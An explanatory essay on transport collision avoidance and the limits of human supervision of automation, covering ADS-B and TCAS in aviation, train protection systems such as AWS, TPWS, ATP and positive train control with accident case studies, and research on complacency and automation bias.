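In 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require aircraft in the busiest airspace to carry ADS-B In, but it repealed the instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued the rule. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, but the bill still had to pass the House to become law.

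NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists 50 new recommendations. None would ban visual separation, although the NTSB wants to prohibit lookout warning for planned railway work. The agency asked the FAA to train controllers in the limits of visual separation, design helicopter routes that stay clear of approach paths, and require ADS-B In with audible alerts. If the FAA does all three, pilots will still separate themselves by eye, but fewer will have to do so where a mistake would lead directly to a collision.

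### Is see-and-avoid good enough in quiet airspace?

Regulators have long defended see-and-avoid by arguing that safeguards should match the risk. In 2007 the FAA said it had not identified ADS-B In as necessary for safety. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked for alerting equipment in busy tour areas, and the FAA replied in 2023 and 2024 that its existing rules were adequate. The FAA changed its position after the Potomac collision, when a senior official testified that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must broadcast their positions.

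Relying on pilots to see other aircraft is much easier to justify where traffic is light. Two aircraft in a block of sky make one pair that could collide, and twelve make 66. If all fly independently, six times the traffic produces roughly 66 times as many encounters. A method that fails in half of all encounters might allow a collision every few years in busy airspace but almost never in quiet airspace. Australia's regulator relied on this kind of reasoning in 2001, when it refused to promise air traffic control for every scheduled flight.

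The FAA also warns that cockpit displays can hold pilots' attention inside the aircraft, even though some traffic may not appear on them. A glider or balloon without an electrical system may not be broadcasting its position, in which case pilots can find it only by looking outside.

But airspace that is quiet overall can be busy in places. On 19 February 2020, two twin-engined training aircraft collided near Mangalore, a country airfield in Victoria, Australia, killing all four people on board. One was climbing away from the airfield and the other was descending towards it. Both were flying under instrument rules but outside controlled airspace, so the controller told them about each other but was not responsible for keeping them apart. The pilots apparently never arranged by radio how to stay clear of each other.

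The aircraft may have met in cloud. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the view from each cockpit to find out whether this mattered. It concluded that even in clear air the pilots would have had little chance of seeing each other in time, and that a cockpit display of the positions aircraft broadcast would have shown them the conflict much earlier.

The Mangalore collision weakens the regulators' case in one respect. The objection in 2001 was to the cost of providing controllers, but a receiver in the cockpit costs far less. In 2022 the Australian government began paying part of the cost of fitting ADS-B equipment to small aircraft. See-and-avoid may still be a reasonable last safeguard where traffic is light, but it is harder to justify as the only safeguard when a cheap alert is available.

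### Überlingen: two instructions at once

Equipment that gives pilots instructions creates a different danger, because someone else may give them the opposite instruction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend.

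Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed. The Russian crew hesitated, but kept descending after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions began, killing 71 people, many of them children.

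If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. German investigators found that the rules and manuals conflicted. Some required pilots to obey TCAS, while the Russian airline's manual gave more weight to the controller. The investigators also criticised the controller's late instruction and the control centre's staffing.

The Überlingen collision supports giving TCAS clear authority over controllers, rather than returning to reliance on pilots seeing other aircraft. Under international rules, pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when a controller says otherwise, and report it so that the controller stops giving contrary instructions. Engineers also changed TCAS to reverse its instructions more reliably when one crew does the opposite of what they were instructed to do. Airbus developed an autopilot that can fly the TCAS instruction itself, so that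 avoiding the other aircraft no longer depends on how quickly the crew respond.

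## What changed when trains could stop without the driver?

Railways have also been reducing their dependence on drivers' reactions since the nineteenth century, a piece at a time and usually after a disaster.

### Armagh, 1889: a brake that fails on

On 12 June 1889, a heavily loaded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to take it to the top in two parts. They uncoupled the rear carriages and left them on one van's handbrake, with stones wedged under some of the wheels. As the front part restarted, it rolled back slightly and nudged the rear part, which ran down the hill into the next train. About 80 people died, many of them children.

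The driver could work the carriages' brakes from the engine, but they stayed on only while the engine supplied suction, so uncoupling the carriages released them. In an automatic system, suction or compressed air holds the brakes off, so a broken or disconnected pipe puts them on.

The government inspector concluded that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision at Armagh. Within three months Parliament made such brakes compulsory on passenger trains. It also required the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of line. Staff at Armagh had sent trains off at timed intervals instead.

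The block system keeps trains apart only if every driver stops at red signals. The automatic brake made it possible to stop a train whose driver did not, because any device that could open the brake pipe could now apply its brakes.

### Harrow, 1952: a warning the driver can cancel

On the morning of 8 October 1952, an overnight express from Perth passed a caution signal and two stop signals at danger, and hit a local train standing at Harrow and Wealdstone station, north of London. An express coming the other way then ran into the wreckage. The accident killed 112 people. The driver of the Perth train was among them, so the inspector could not establish why he had missed the signals. But a warning in the cab would have helped whether the driver was distracted or had lost sight of the signals in the mist, and the inspector pressed for one across the network. The Great Western Railway had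 used such warnings since 1906, and British Railways was already testing its own design. This became the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which works as follows:

1. The train passes over magnets between the rails, about 180 metres before a signal.
2. If the signal is green, an electromagnet is on and a bell or chime sounds in the cab.
3. If the signal is yellow or red, the electromagnet is off and a horn sounds.
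4. The driver has two or three seconds to press a button. The horn then stops, and a yellow and black disc appears as a reminder.
5. If the driver does not press the button, the emergency brake comes on.

Unlike the warning, the all-clear needs electricity, so a power cut at the trackside produces a false alarm rather than a false all-clear.

AWS stops the train if the driver does not respond to the horn, perhaps because of sleep or illness. But if the driver presses the button by habit, the train carries on, even past a red signal. The horn is the same for yellow and red. A driver following another train on a busy line may hear it at one yellow signal after another, and pressing the button is the right response each time. The driver may then press it by habit when a signal is red.

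### Devices that check the driver is awake

Many trains also have a device that checks on the driver between signals. The oldest kind is the dead man's pedal or handle, which applies the brakes if the driver releases it. The device cannot detect that a driver has collapsed if his body is still pressing it. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal down. The train sped up and left the rails on a curve, killing him and six other people.

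Newer devices sound a tone at intervals, and the driver must respond within a few seconds. Bosch and colleagues report that this becomes so automatic that drivers can keep responding correctly while their vigilance falls. The correct response is always the same movement, whatever is on the line ahead, so drivers can make it without looking out of the window. The lookout at Hest Bank had kept pressing his vigilance switch but still failed to warn his gang.

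Bosch and colleagues looked for a better measure. They tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway, before and after an hour-long memory task designed to tire them. Heart rate variability and breathing changed as expected in both settings. The researchers also expected tired drivers to miss more activations of the dead man's handle, but the behavioural measures showed no clear pattern. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

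### How TPWS and ATP stop a train

Equipment can stop a train whose driver cancels warnings by habit only if it distinguishes red signals from yellow ones and applies the brakes whatever the driver presses. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) does this with pairs of radio loops between the rails. The loops at the signal transmit only when it is red, and they trigger the emergency brakes of a train that passes over them.

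A train needs room to stop, however. British signals usually have a safety margin of about 180 metres beyond them. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the rate of braking:

distance = v² ÷ 2a

An emergency brake that slows a train at 12% of gravity (1.18 metres per second, every second) can stop it within 180 metres only from about 46 mph or less. To catch faster trains, TPWS has a second pair of loops some way before the signal. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. With loops 18 metres apart and a one-second timer, the equipment stops any train doing more than 18 metres per second, or 40 mph. If those loops are 350 metres before the signal, a train can be doing almost 80 mph and still stop within the 180-metre margin. Faster trains may need additional loops.

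The brakes come on automatically at a red signal, even if the driver does nothing or has just cancelled the AWS horn. They stay on for about a minute, but a driver who thinks the train stopped because they responded late to AWS may then reset the equipment out of habit and drive on past the red without speaking to the signaller.

Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises the train all the time instead of at a few places. The track or a radio link sends the train the distance to the next point where it must stop, along with speed limits and gradients. A computer on the train uses the stopping-distance formula to calculate the highest safe speed at each moment. If the train goes faster, the system warns the driver and then brakes. The driver cannot cancel the limit, so the system stops the train even if the driver does nothing or presses buttons by habit.

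### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed two warning signals without slowing. The driver braked when he saw the next signal at red, but too late to avoid a freight train crossing in front of him at Southall. Seven people died. The train had both AWS and ATP, but neither was on. Staff had isolated AWS after it developed a fault, while ATP was part of a trial and the driver was not qualified to use it. The rules still allowed the train to run at full speed.

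Professor John Uff's inquiry held the driver responsible for missing the signals, but it also criticised the train's maintenance and the decision to run it without a working warning system. A driver used to hearing a horn at every yellow signal could easily take silence to mean that the signals were green, just as the lookout at Peterborough took a motionless flag to mean that no train was coming.

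The Automatic Warning System was working at Ladbroke Grove, two miles outside Paddington station, on 5 October 1999. A driver who had qualified about two weeks earlier cancelled the warning for a red signal, accelerated past the signal and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. The collision killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that overhead equipment obscured the signal, and Cullen thought low sunlight had probably misled the driver into seeing a signal to proceed. He put much of the blame on poor driver training and on the track company, Railtrack, which had not acted on the earlier incidents.

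Ladbroke Grove showed that a working AWS was not enough, whereas Southall could be read as an argument for keeping AWS switched on. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry could blame sunlight, the signal or the driver's training, but equipment that braked the train at the red signal would have guarded against all three.

### What is full protection worth?

Britain had already decided against fitting full ATP everywhere. After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, Anthony Hidden's inquiry recommended ATP across the network, although a wiring fault had caused the collision. British Rail tried ATP on two routes and in 1994 estimated that a national scheme would cost about £14 million for each life saved, several times what the railway normally thought reasonable. The government accepted that the money would do more good elsewhere.

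TPWS was much cheaper because it needed equipment only at selected signals and speed restrictions. The government made regulations requiring it in August 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove accident, which hastened its introduction. Uff and Cullen then held a joint inquiry into train protection. In 2001 they supported TPWS as the quick remedy, with a European form of ATP to follow on faster lines. They accepted that the usual test of cost per life saved would not justify the more expensive system.

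An invented example shows why the cheaper system looked attractive. Suppose trains passing red signals would kill 100 people over 25 years:

| | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | £500 million | 70 | £7 million |
| Full system | £1,500 million | 95 | £16 million |
| Going from basic to full | £1,000 million | 25 | £40 million |

Once a railway has the basic system, it should compare any upgrade with the £40 million in the bottom row. Spending that money on level crossings might save more people. If higher fares funded the upgrade, some passengers might also switch to driving, which is more dangerous.

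But the method depends heavily on an estimate of future deaths, and most of those deaths come in a few accidents. From 1989 to 1999, seven British collisions in which trains had passed signals at danger killed 55 people, or five a year, and 31 of them died at Ladbroke Grove. An analyst who made the same calculation a month before Ladbroke Grove would have counted 24 deaths, a little over two a year, and estimated a cost per life saved more than twice as high.

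### Did the risk fall?

TPWS was in place across the network by the end of 2003. If fatal collisions had continued at the rate of 1989 to 1999, Britain would have had about 16 in the next 25 years. It had none until October 2024. Starting the count in 1989 exaggerates the difference a little, since two of the seven collisions happened within three days in March that year, but the difference is too large to be luck.

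TPWS probably does not account for all of the improvement. There were also no such collisions between 2000 and 2003, while engineers were still installing it, though the old rate would have produced two or three. Either better driver training and more attention to badly placed signals helped, or the railway was lucky for those few years.

Drivers still pass signals at danger about 300 times a year. By around 2010, the industry estimated that the risk from these errors had fallen by some 90% since 2001, although the number of errors had fallen much less. The risk estimate comes from a model, but the pattern is what one would expect if the equipment stops trains sooner without making drivers less likely to err.

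### Chatsworth and the American bill

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while texting and collided head-on with a freight train, and 25 people died. The NTSB blamed the texting and found that the lack of positive train control had contributed. The agency had been asking for such a system since about 1970. Five weeks after the collision, a new law required railroads to install it on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous cargoes.

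Positive train control is an American form of ATP, and on most freight lines it works mainly by radio and satellite:

1. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line, with its gradients and speed limits.
2. It finds the train's position by satellite and by counting wheel turns.
3. It receives by radio the signals, the positions of points, the limits of the train's authority and any work zones.
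4. It calculates how far the train needs to stop, and warns the driver as that distance runs out.
5. If the driver does not slow down enough, it applies the brakes.

With automatic protection, the train at Chatsworth would have stopped before the red signal even if the driver had ignored every warning. The system doesn't prevent collisions at level crossings or detect every broken rail, and drivers still have to watch for the train ahead when they are allowed to approach it at low speed.

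| System | If the driver does nothing | If the driver cancels warnings by habit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The train stops | The train carries on, even past a red signal |
| TPWS | The train stops at a red signal that has the loops | The train still stops, but the driver may reset the equipment and drive on |
| ATP | The train stops before the red signal | The train still stops |
| Positive train control | The train stops before the red signal or work zone | The train still stops |

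In 2010 FRA estimated that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of less than $0.7 billion. FRA could not reject it on those grounds because Congress had ordered it. The railroads finished at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline, and the freight companies said they had spent more than $10 billion.

The NTSB has counted 154 accidents over half a century that the system could have prevented. They killed just over 300 people, or about six a year. If the system now prevents six deaths a year for 20 years, its $10 billion cost works out at about $83 million per life saved. That figure leaves out injuries, damage and the possibility of an accident worse than any on record. In 2005 a freight train ran through wrongly set points at Graniteville, South Carolina, and leaking chlorine helped to kill nine people in a small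 town. The same leak in a city could kill many more. Even so, supporters would need to give such a disaster a great deal of weight for the benefits to match the cost.

### Elstow, 19 June 2026

Britain's choice of the cheaper system left many signals without TPWS. The regulations concentrated on signals protecting junctions, where trains' paths cross. On most stretches of plain line, stopping at a red signal still depends on AWS and the driver.

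On 19 June 2026, the 15:50 train from Nottingham to London passed a green signal south of Bedford and received a false AWS warning. The emergency brake stopped it near Elstow, and the signalling system correctly turned the signal behind it red (Railnews, *Bedford crash train had passed red signal*, 2026). The next train, the 16:40 from Corby, passed two yellow signals and the red one and ran into the back of the stationary train, according to a summary by the law firm Gordons, *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026). The driver of the Corby train died, and more than 160 people were injured.

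Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* gives the speeds from RAIB's interim report of 1 October. The Corby train was doing 58 mph and accelerating when it passed the red signal. It had reached 76 mph when the driver first braked, about ten seconds before the collision, and it hit the other train at about 50 mph. Video from the front of the train shows that the signal was correctly red. According to *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026), a news report on the same findings, the driver acknowledged the AWS warning and the train kept accelerating until the stationary train came into view. If so, AWS worked as designed, and the driver's response switched it off.

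ASLEF, the train drivers' union, argued that TPWS would have prevented the accident if the signal had had it (Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*). The speeds RAIB reported support this. The train slowed from 76 to 50 mph in its last ten seconds, covering about 280 metres. Braking at the same rate from 58 mph, it would have stopped in about 285 metres. The stationary train was much farther than that from the signal, because the moving train had first accelerated from 58 to 76 mph. Even at 1 metre per second every second, which is brisk for a train, that would have taken another 240 metres. Automatic braking at the signal would very probably have stopped the moving train well short of the stationary one.

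RAIB does not yet know why the driver passed the signal, or whether the systems on the Corby train, a new type called class 810, worked as they should. Turner reports that another class 810 received a false warning at the same green signal in the following weeks, which suggests a fault that can recur there. ORR (2026), the railway safety regulator, is separately investigating under health and safety law.

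The false alarm matters as much as the missed signal. AWS is supposed to stop the train if it fails, for safety. Here that left a train standing on a main line, where a second driver had to notice a red signal that would normally have been green.

### Too fast on a green signal

TPWS also does little for a driver who obeys the colour of a signal but misreads the route. Where a train is about to leave a fast line over slow points, the signalling often holds the junction signal at red until the train is close, to make the driver slow down. The signal then turns green, and a row of white lights shows which way the points are set. In a series of recent incidents, drivers have reacted to the green and accelerated. The speeds come from RAIB's *Overspeed at Cambridge Junction, Hertfordshire, 11 December 2025* (2026):

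| Date | Place | Speed limit | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Spital Junction, Peterborough | 30 mph, then 25 | 76 mph |
| May 2023 | Spital Junction, Peterborough | 30 mph, then 25 | 66 mph |
| September 2024 | Manor Park, London | 25 mph | 45 mph |
| February 2025 | Grantham South Junction | 25 mph | about 55 mph |
| September 2025 | Grantham South Junction | 25 mph | 56 mph |
| December 2025 | Cambridge Junction, Hitchin | 25 mph | 56 mph |

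The sideways force on a curve rises with the square of the speed, so a train crossing 25 mph points at 56 mph experiences about five times the force it would at the limit. Passengers fell from their seats at Cambridge Junction, and the 2022 train at Spital almost overturned.

The driver at Cambridge Junction had slowed to about 25 mph when the signal 585 metres ahead changed. Modern trains accelerate quickly, and 32 seconds later this one was doing 56 mph. The driver had qualified 11 days earlier, expected to take the faster route over a flyover, and misread the white lights. No passenger trains are timetabled over the slow route, and on weekdays signallers send at most one or two that way. This is an example of the prevalence effect, since drivers hardly ever see the signal that matters. Experience does not prevent it, as the driver at Spital in 2023 had ten years' experience and was a mentor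 to others.

After the first Spital incident, RAIB recommended that the railway identify its risky junctions and protect them. Those recommendations were still open in April 2026. Full ATP would enforce the lower speed limit, but in RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), chief inspector Andrew Hall wrote that fitting ATP everywhere in Britain was "a very long way off", and warned against hoping that the results of overspeeding would always be so mild.

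### Where protection itself gives out

The Cambrian line in Wales, unlike the line at Elstow, already had ATP. It uses a modern form, the European Train Control System (ETCS), and has no conventional trackside signals. On 21 October 2024, a train there braked for a passing loop at Talerddig, slid through it and hit an oncoming train on the single line beyond. One passenger died in what was Britain's first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years.

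RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) found that the rails were slippery, as they often are in October. The train ran 1,080 metres past its stopping place with its brakes on. ATP can apply the brakes, but it cannot make the wheels grip the rails. By the stopping-distance calculation, a train at 50 mph that brakes at 12% of gravity needs about 210 metres to stop, and one with only 3% grip needs about 850. On a 1 in 50 downhill slope, a train with 2% grip does not slow at all, which is close to what happened beyond the loop.

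Trains carry sand to restore grip. The automatic sander on this one did not work, probably because of electrical faults. The driver could also start an emergency sander by pressing a yellow plunger. Investigators calculated that the train would have stopped in the loop if the driver had used it along with the emergency brake, according to Lancefield in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system*. The driver did not recall any training on it and said that using it "had not occurred to them". The backup to the automatic protection therefore still depended on the driver thinking to use it. Nothing in the track layout or signalling would have stopped a train that overran.

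Software can also fail without any sign of trouble. RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a morning in October 2017 when the signalling computer, after restarting overnight, stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. The signallers' screens still showed the limits as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at 50 mph where the limit was 19 mph. The fault came to light because a driver noticed information missing from his display and reported it. Engineers call this a wrong-side failure, one that leaves a system less safe instead of stopping the trains. RAIB is examining another wrong-side failure of ETCS, near Welshpool on 15 September 2026, but has not yet published what went wrong.

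When protection equipment is known to have failed, the railway must either run trains without it or stop them. If protection makes a collision 100 times less likely but is out of action 1% of the time, about half of the remaining risk falls within that 1%. An accident happened while protection was out of action at Cayce, South Carolina, in 2018. The railroad had switched off the signals while it installed positive train control, and an Amtrak train ran through wrongly set points into a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew.

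A far worse accident followed in October 2026 near Urda, south of Madrid in Spain, when a high-speed train ran into the back of another standing at a signal, killing at least 69 people. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) says that the investigators date the sequence from 8:31 that morning, when a fault in the line's automatic protection forced a change in how trains ran. The collision came 22 minutes later, at 160 to 200 km/h. The investigators have not settled on a cause and are examining what the drivers and the control room said to one another in those 22 minutes.

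## Do people watch well when a machine does the work?

At Talerddig the automatic protection did almost everything, and the driver had one yellow plunger to remember in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people with jobs of this kind. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft.

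Designers, she suggested, may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. But designers make mistakes too, and the operator keeps whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the equipment and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge gave five reasons why this is hard:

1. Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Yet people usually have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.
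2. Knowledge fades too. Plants in 1983 relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge noted concern that later generations would not have that experience.
3. Understanding what a process is doing takes time. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information.
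4. People watch badly when almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
5. If a computer does the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

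Her fourth reason overstates its evidence. Citing Mackworth, she called it "humanly impossible" to keep watching effectively for unlikely faults beyond about half an hour, but his volunteers' decline was modest. Her other reasons would apply even to an operator whose attention never declined.

Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic equipment should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She rejected staging false computer failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. If a failure would be too fast for a person to handle and no reliable automatic response exists, she thought nobody should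 build the plant unless they could accept the consequences of failure.

### Catching what the computer misses

Raja Parasuraman, who had studied how people listen for rare sounds, later measured how well they supervise a computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a computer watched four dials. A pointer drifted from its normal position at sixteen unpredictable moments in every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of these faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

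The researchers told participants to concentrate on the steering and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. They varied how many faults the computer caught:

| Group | Faults the computer caught in each ten minutes | Faults left for the person | How well people caught them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 | Poorly throughout |
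| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 | Poorly throughout |
| Varying | 14 and 9, alternating | 2 and 7, alternating | More than 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the varying group did better in every later period. For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the varying group. Everyone had detected faults well when watching the dials by hand, so ability does not explain the difference.

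People supervising the worse of the two constant computers missed faults just as the others did, even though their computer overlooked seven faults out of 16 and its record did not justify their trust. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought people make up their minds early about a machine that behaves consistently and then stop reconsidering.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the complacency effect in 40 participants after about 20 minutes of automation. The problem came from dividing their attention, since people detected faults very efficiently when watching the dials was their only task, regardless of how the computer behaved. But faults occurred about every 38 seconds in the 1992 design, so this doesn't show that people would watch well through a long, uneventful shift.

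The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A busy person who checks the dials at a sensible rate will still miss some faults, so to prove complacency, researchers need to show that people look less often than they should. That is a fair criticism of experiments that count only detections. But a sensible supervisor would surely look more often at a computer that misses seven faults than at one that misses two, and the results showed no sign of that.

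### Not looking, and looking but trusting the machine

Psychologists use "complacency" to mean failing to check a machine often enough, as when a driver follows a satnav without looking at the road signs. Automation bias is giving too much weight to what a machine reports, even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a driver reads "no through road" and follows the satnav anyway.

Automation bias can lead people to do the wrong thing because a machine advised it, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The second error is hard to tell apart from complacency, since a person who isn't watching will also do nothing.

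Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can show that the driver has stopped looking at the road, but not that the driver has seen a hazard and assumed the car would deal with it.

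### Four trains at Stratford

On 26 December 2023, Brian Mitchell, aged 72, got off an Underground train at Stratford, in east London, and sat on a bench near the far end of platform 13. His blood alcohol level was more than three times the drink-drive limit. After 48 minutes he stood up, stumbled forward and fell about 0.7 metres onto the track. Nobody was near. He tried and failed to climb back, then lay down beside the rail closest to the platform.

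Trains on that line, the Jubilee line, normally drive themselves. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, brakes for signals and stops it in the right place. The train operator in the cab works the doors, starts the train and is supposed to look out for people on the line. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025) describes what happened when four trains arrived after the fall at 14:45:

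| Time | What the operator of the arriving train did |
|---|---|
| 14:50 | Did not see Mitchell. Remembered a colleague on the platform, looking at a bag |
| 14:57 | Did not see Mitchell. Remembered another colleague, and someone walking away |
| 15:05 | Saw what looked like an inflatable doll, and did not stop |
| 15:17 | Saw a body and "froze" while ATO brought the train to its normal stop |

The bag was Mitchell's. Three of the trains also ran over the spot on their way out, but by then he was hidden underneath them.

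The third operator noticed that the object looked partly human. But a train had just left the station, and the operator assumed that if a person were on the track, somebody would have stopped the trains. This resembles automation bias, although the operator wrongly trusted the rest of the railway rather than a computer. The operator phoned the control room at 15:11. The controller established that the object was about the size of a person, but did not stop or warn other trains. A member of staff went to look, found Mitchell and radioed a colleague, but did not signal to the fourth train as it came in. Its operator did see him, but ATO was driving, so doing nothing let the train carry on.

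RAIB tested whether the first operator could have stopped. It laid a dark, person-sized object on the track and ran a train towards it at the same speed, about 30 km/h. The test operator first saw the object 112 metres away and could tell it was dangerous at about 40 metres, which London Underground had calculated was the last point at which the train could begin braking and still stop in time. The train covers the distance between those points in less than nine seconds. The test operator also knew that something was there, and the trials with alerted pilots suggested that expecting to see something helps a great deal. An attentive operator could have stopped, but with little to spare.

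It is not certain why the first operator missed him. RAIB thought that seeing a colleague might have distracted the operator, and that ATO might have reduced the operator's attention. A person driving by hand has to look ahead to stop the train in the right place, and ATO removes that reason to look. A monotonous task that demands little can also leave people less able to deal with something new.

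In January 2024 RAIB inspectors watched 34 trains arrive at Stratford. Two operators were putting on coats, one was putting on a backpack and one was standing at the cab door, away from the controls. A month later the inspectors saw none of this at Stratford or another terminus, but by then operators may have known why the inspectors were there.

RAIB called the effect of ATO only a "possible" factor, and there is evidence against giving it much weight. At Waterloo in 2020, a train driven by hand hit a passenger lying on the track. The operator had been concentrating on the platform and the stopping point. In London Underground's own risk model, an operator had a 58% chance of seeing a fallen person. If each operator had that chance independently, two in a row would miss somebody about 18% of the time. The first two misses at Stratford are therefore weak evidence that ATO had made these operators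 unusually inattentive. The misses also fit a simpler explanation, that operators are generally a poor safeguard against this hazard.

London Underground seems to have partly accepted this. Its rule book told operators to brake for a person on the track, but its risk assessments for Stratford did not list operator braking among the safeguards. From June 2021 to May 2024, 13 people fell from Jubilee line platforms and trains struck five of them, about five times as many as the model predicted.

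### What the coroner asked for

RAIB recommended that London Underground consider technology that could detect a person on the track and then warn staff or stop the train. It also asked for a review of how underload affects operators using ATO.

Two years later, the coroner was not satisfied with progress. In *Brian Mitchell*, a formal report on preventing future deaths, Irvine (2025) wrote that Stratford still had no such equipment and that no clear data showed that training had improved operators' concentration. The inquest had heard that the first collision was probably avoidable, since an attentive operator could have stopped many metres short.

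Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, replied that RAIB had found ATO to be a possible factor, not a likely one, and had never found that the collision was probably avoidable. This is correct, although RAIB did conclude that the train could have stopped if the operator had seen Mitchell and braked in time. The "many metres" seem overstated, given a test in which the operator recognised the danger at roughly the last possible moment.

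By December 2025 Transport for London had retrained all 3,500 operators. It said it could not quantify the effect, because falls are rare. Its reviews of operators at work found that they were watching the track as they arrived. But assessors sometimes ride in the cab, and operators are likely to watch more carefully when one is there.

The detection trials are more promising. Since December 2025, software has been analysing pictures from existing cameras at three Central line stations to find people on the track. Staff do not yet act on its alerts because some are still false. Even when it works, it will provide warnings, not automatic protection. At Stratford, nobody stopped the fourth train, although it arrived nearly six minutes after the third operator's phone call. A detector wired to the train's brakes would not depend on that chain of calls, but each false alert would stop a train.

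### Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia

Drivers of automated cars face the same problem at higher speeds. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to intervene. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross its path. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed a one-second delay into its own hard braking to prevent false alarms.

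The operator of the Uber test car had been looking at a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

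Cars sold to the public mostly offer partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes, eight days apart in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es were using the BlueCruise system.

In San Antonio, a Ford was going nearly 75 mph at night when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators said the Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, from the consumer site CarComplaints, reports that the driver received two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the impact, when the Ford was about a kilometre away. In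 Philadelphia, a Ford going 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars, killing two people. The driver was drunk and had been using her phone.

In two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation and that the equipment meant to detect distracted drivers could miss glances away from the road. Ford pointed out that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures, and has said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. Some systems of this kind are poor at detecting stationary vehicles, so the driver must catch a hazard that the automation is likely to miss.

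The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash, because a drunk driver on her phone might have crashed even without BlueCruise, perhaps sooner.

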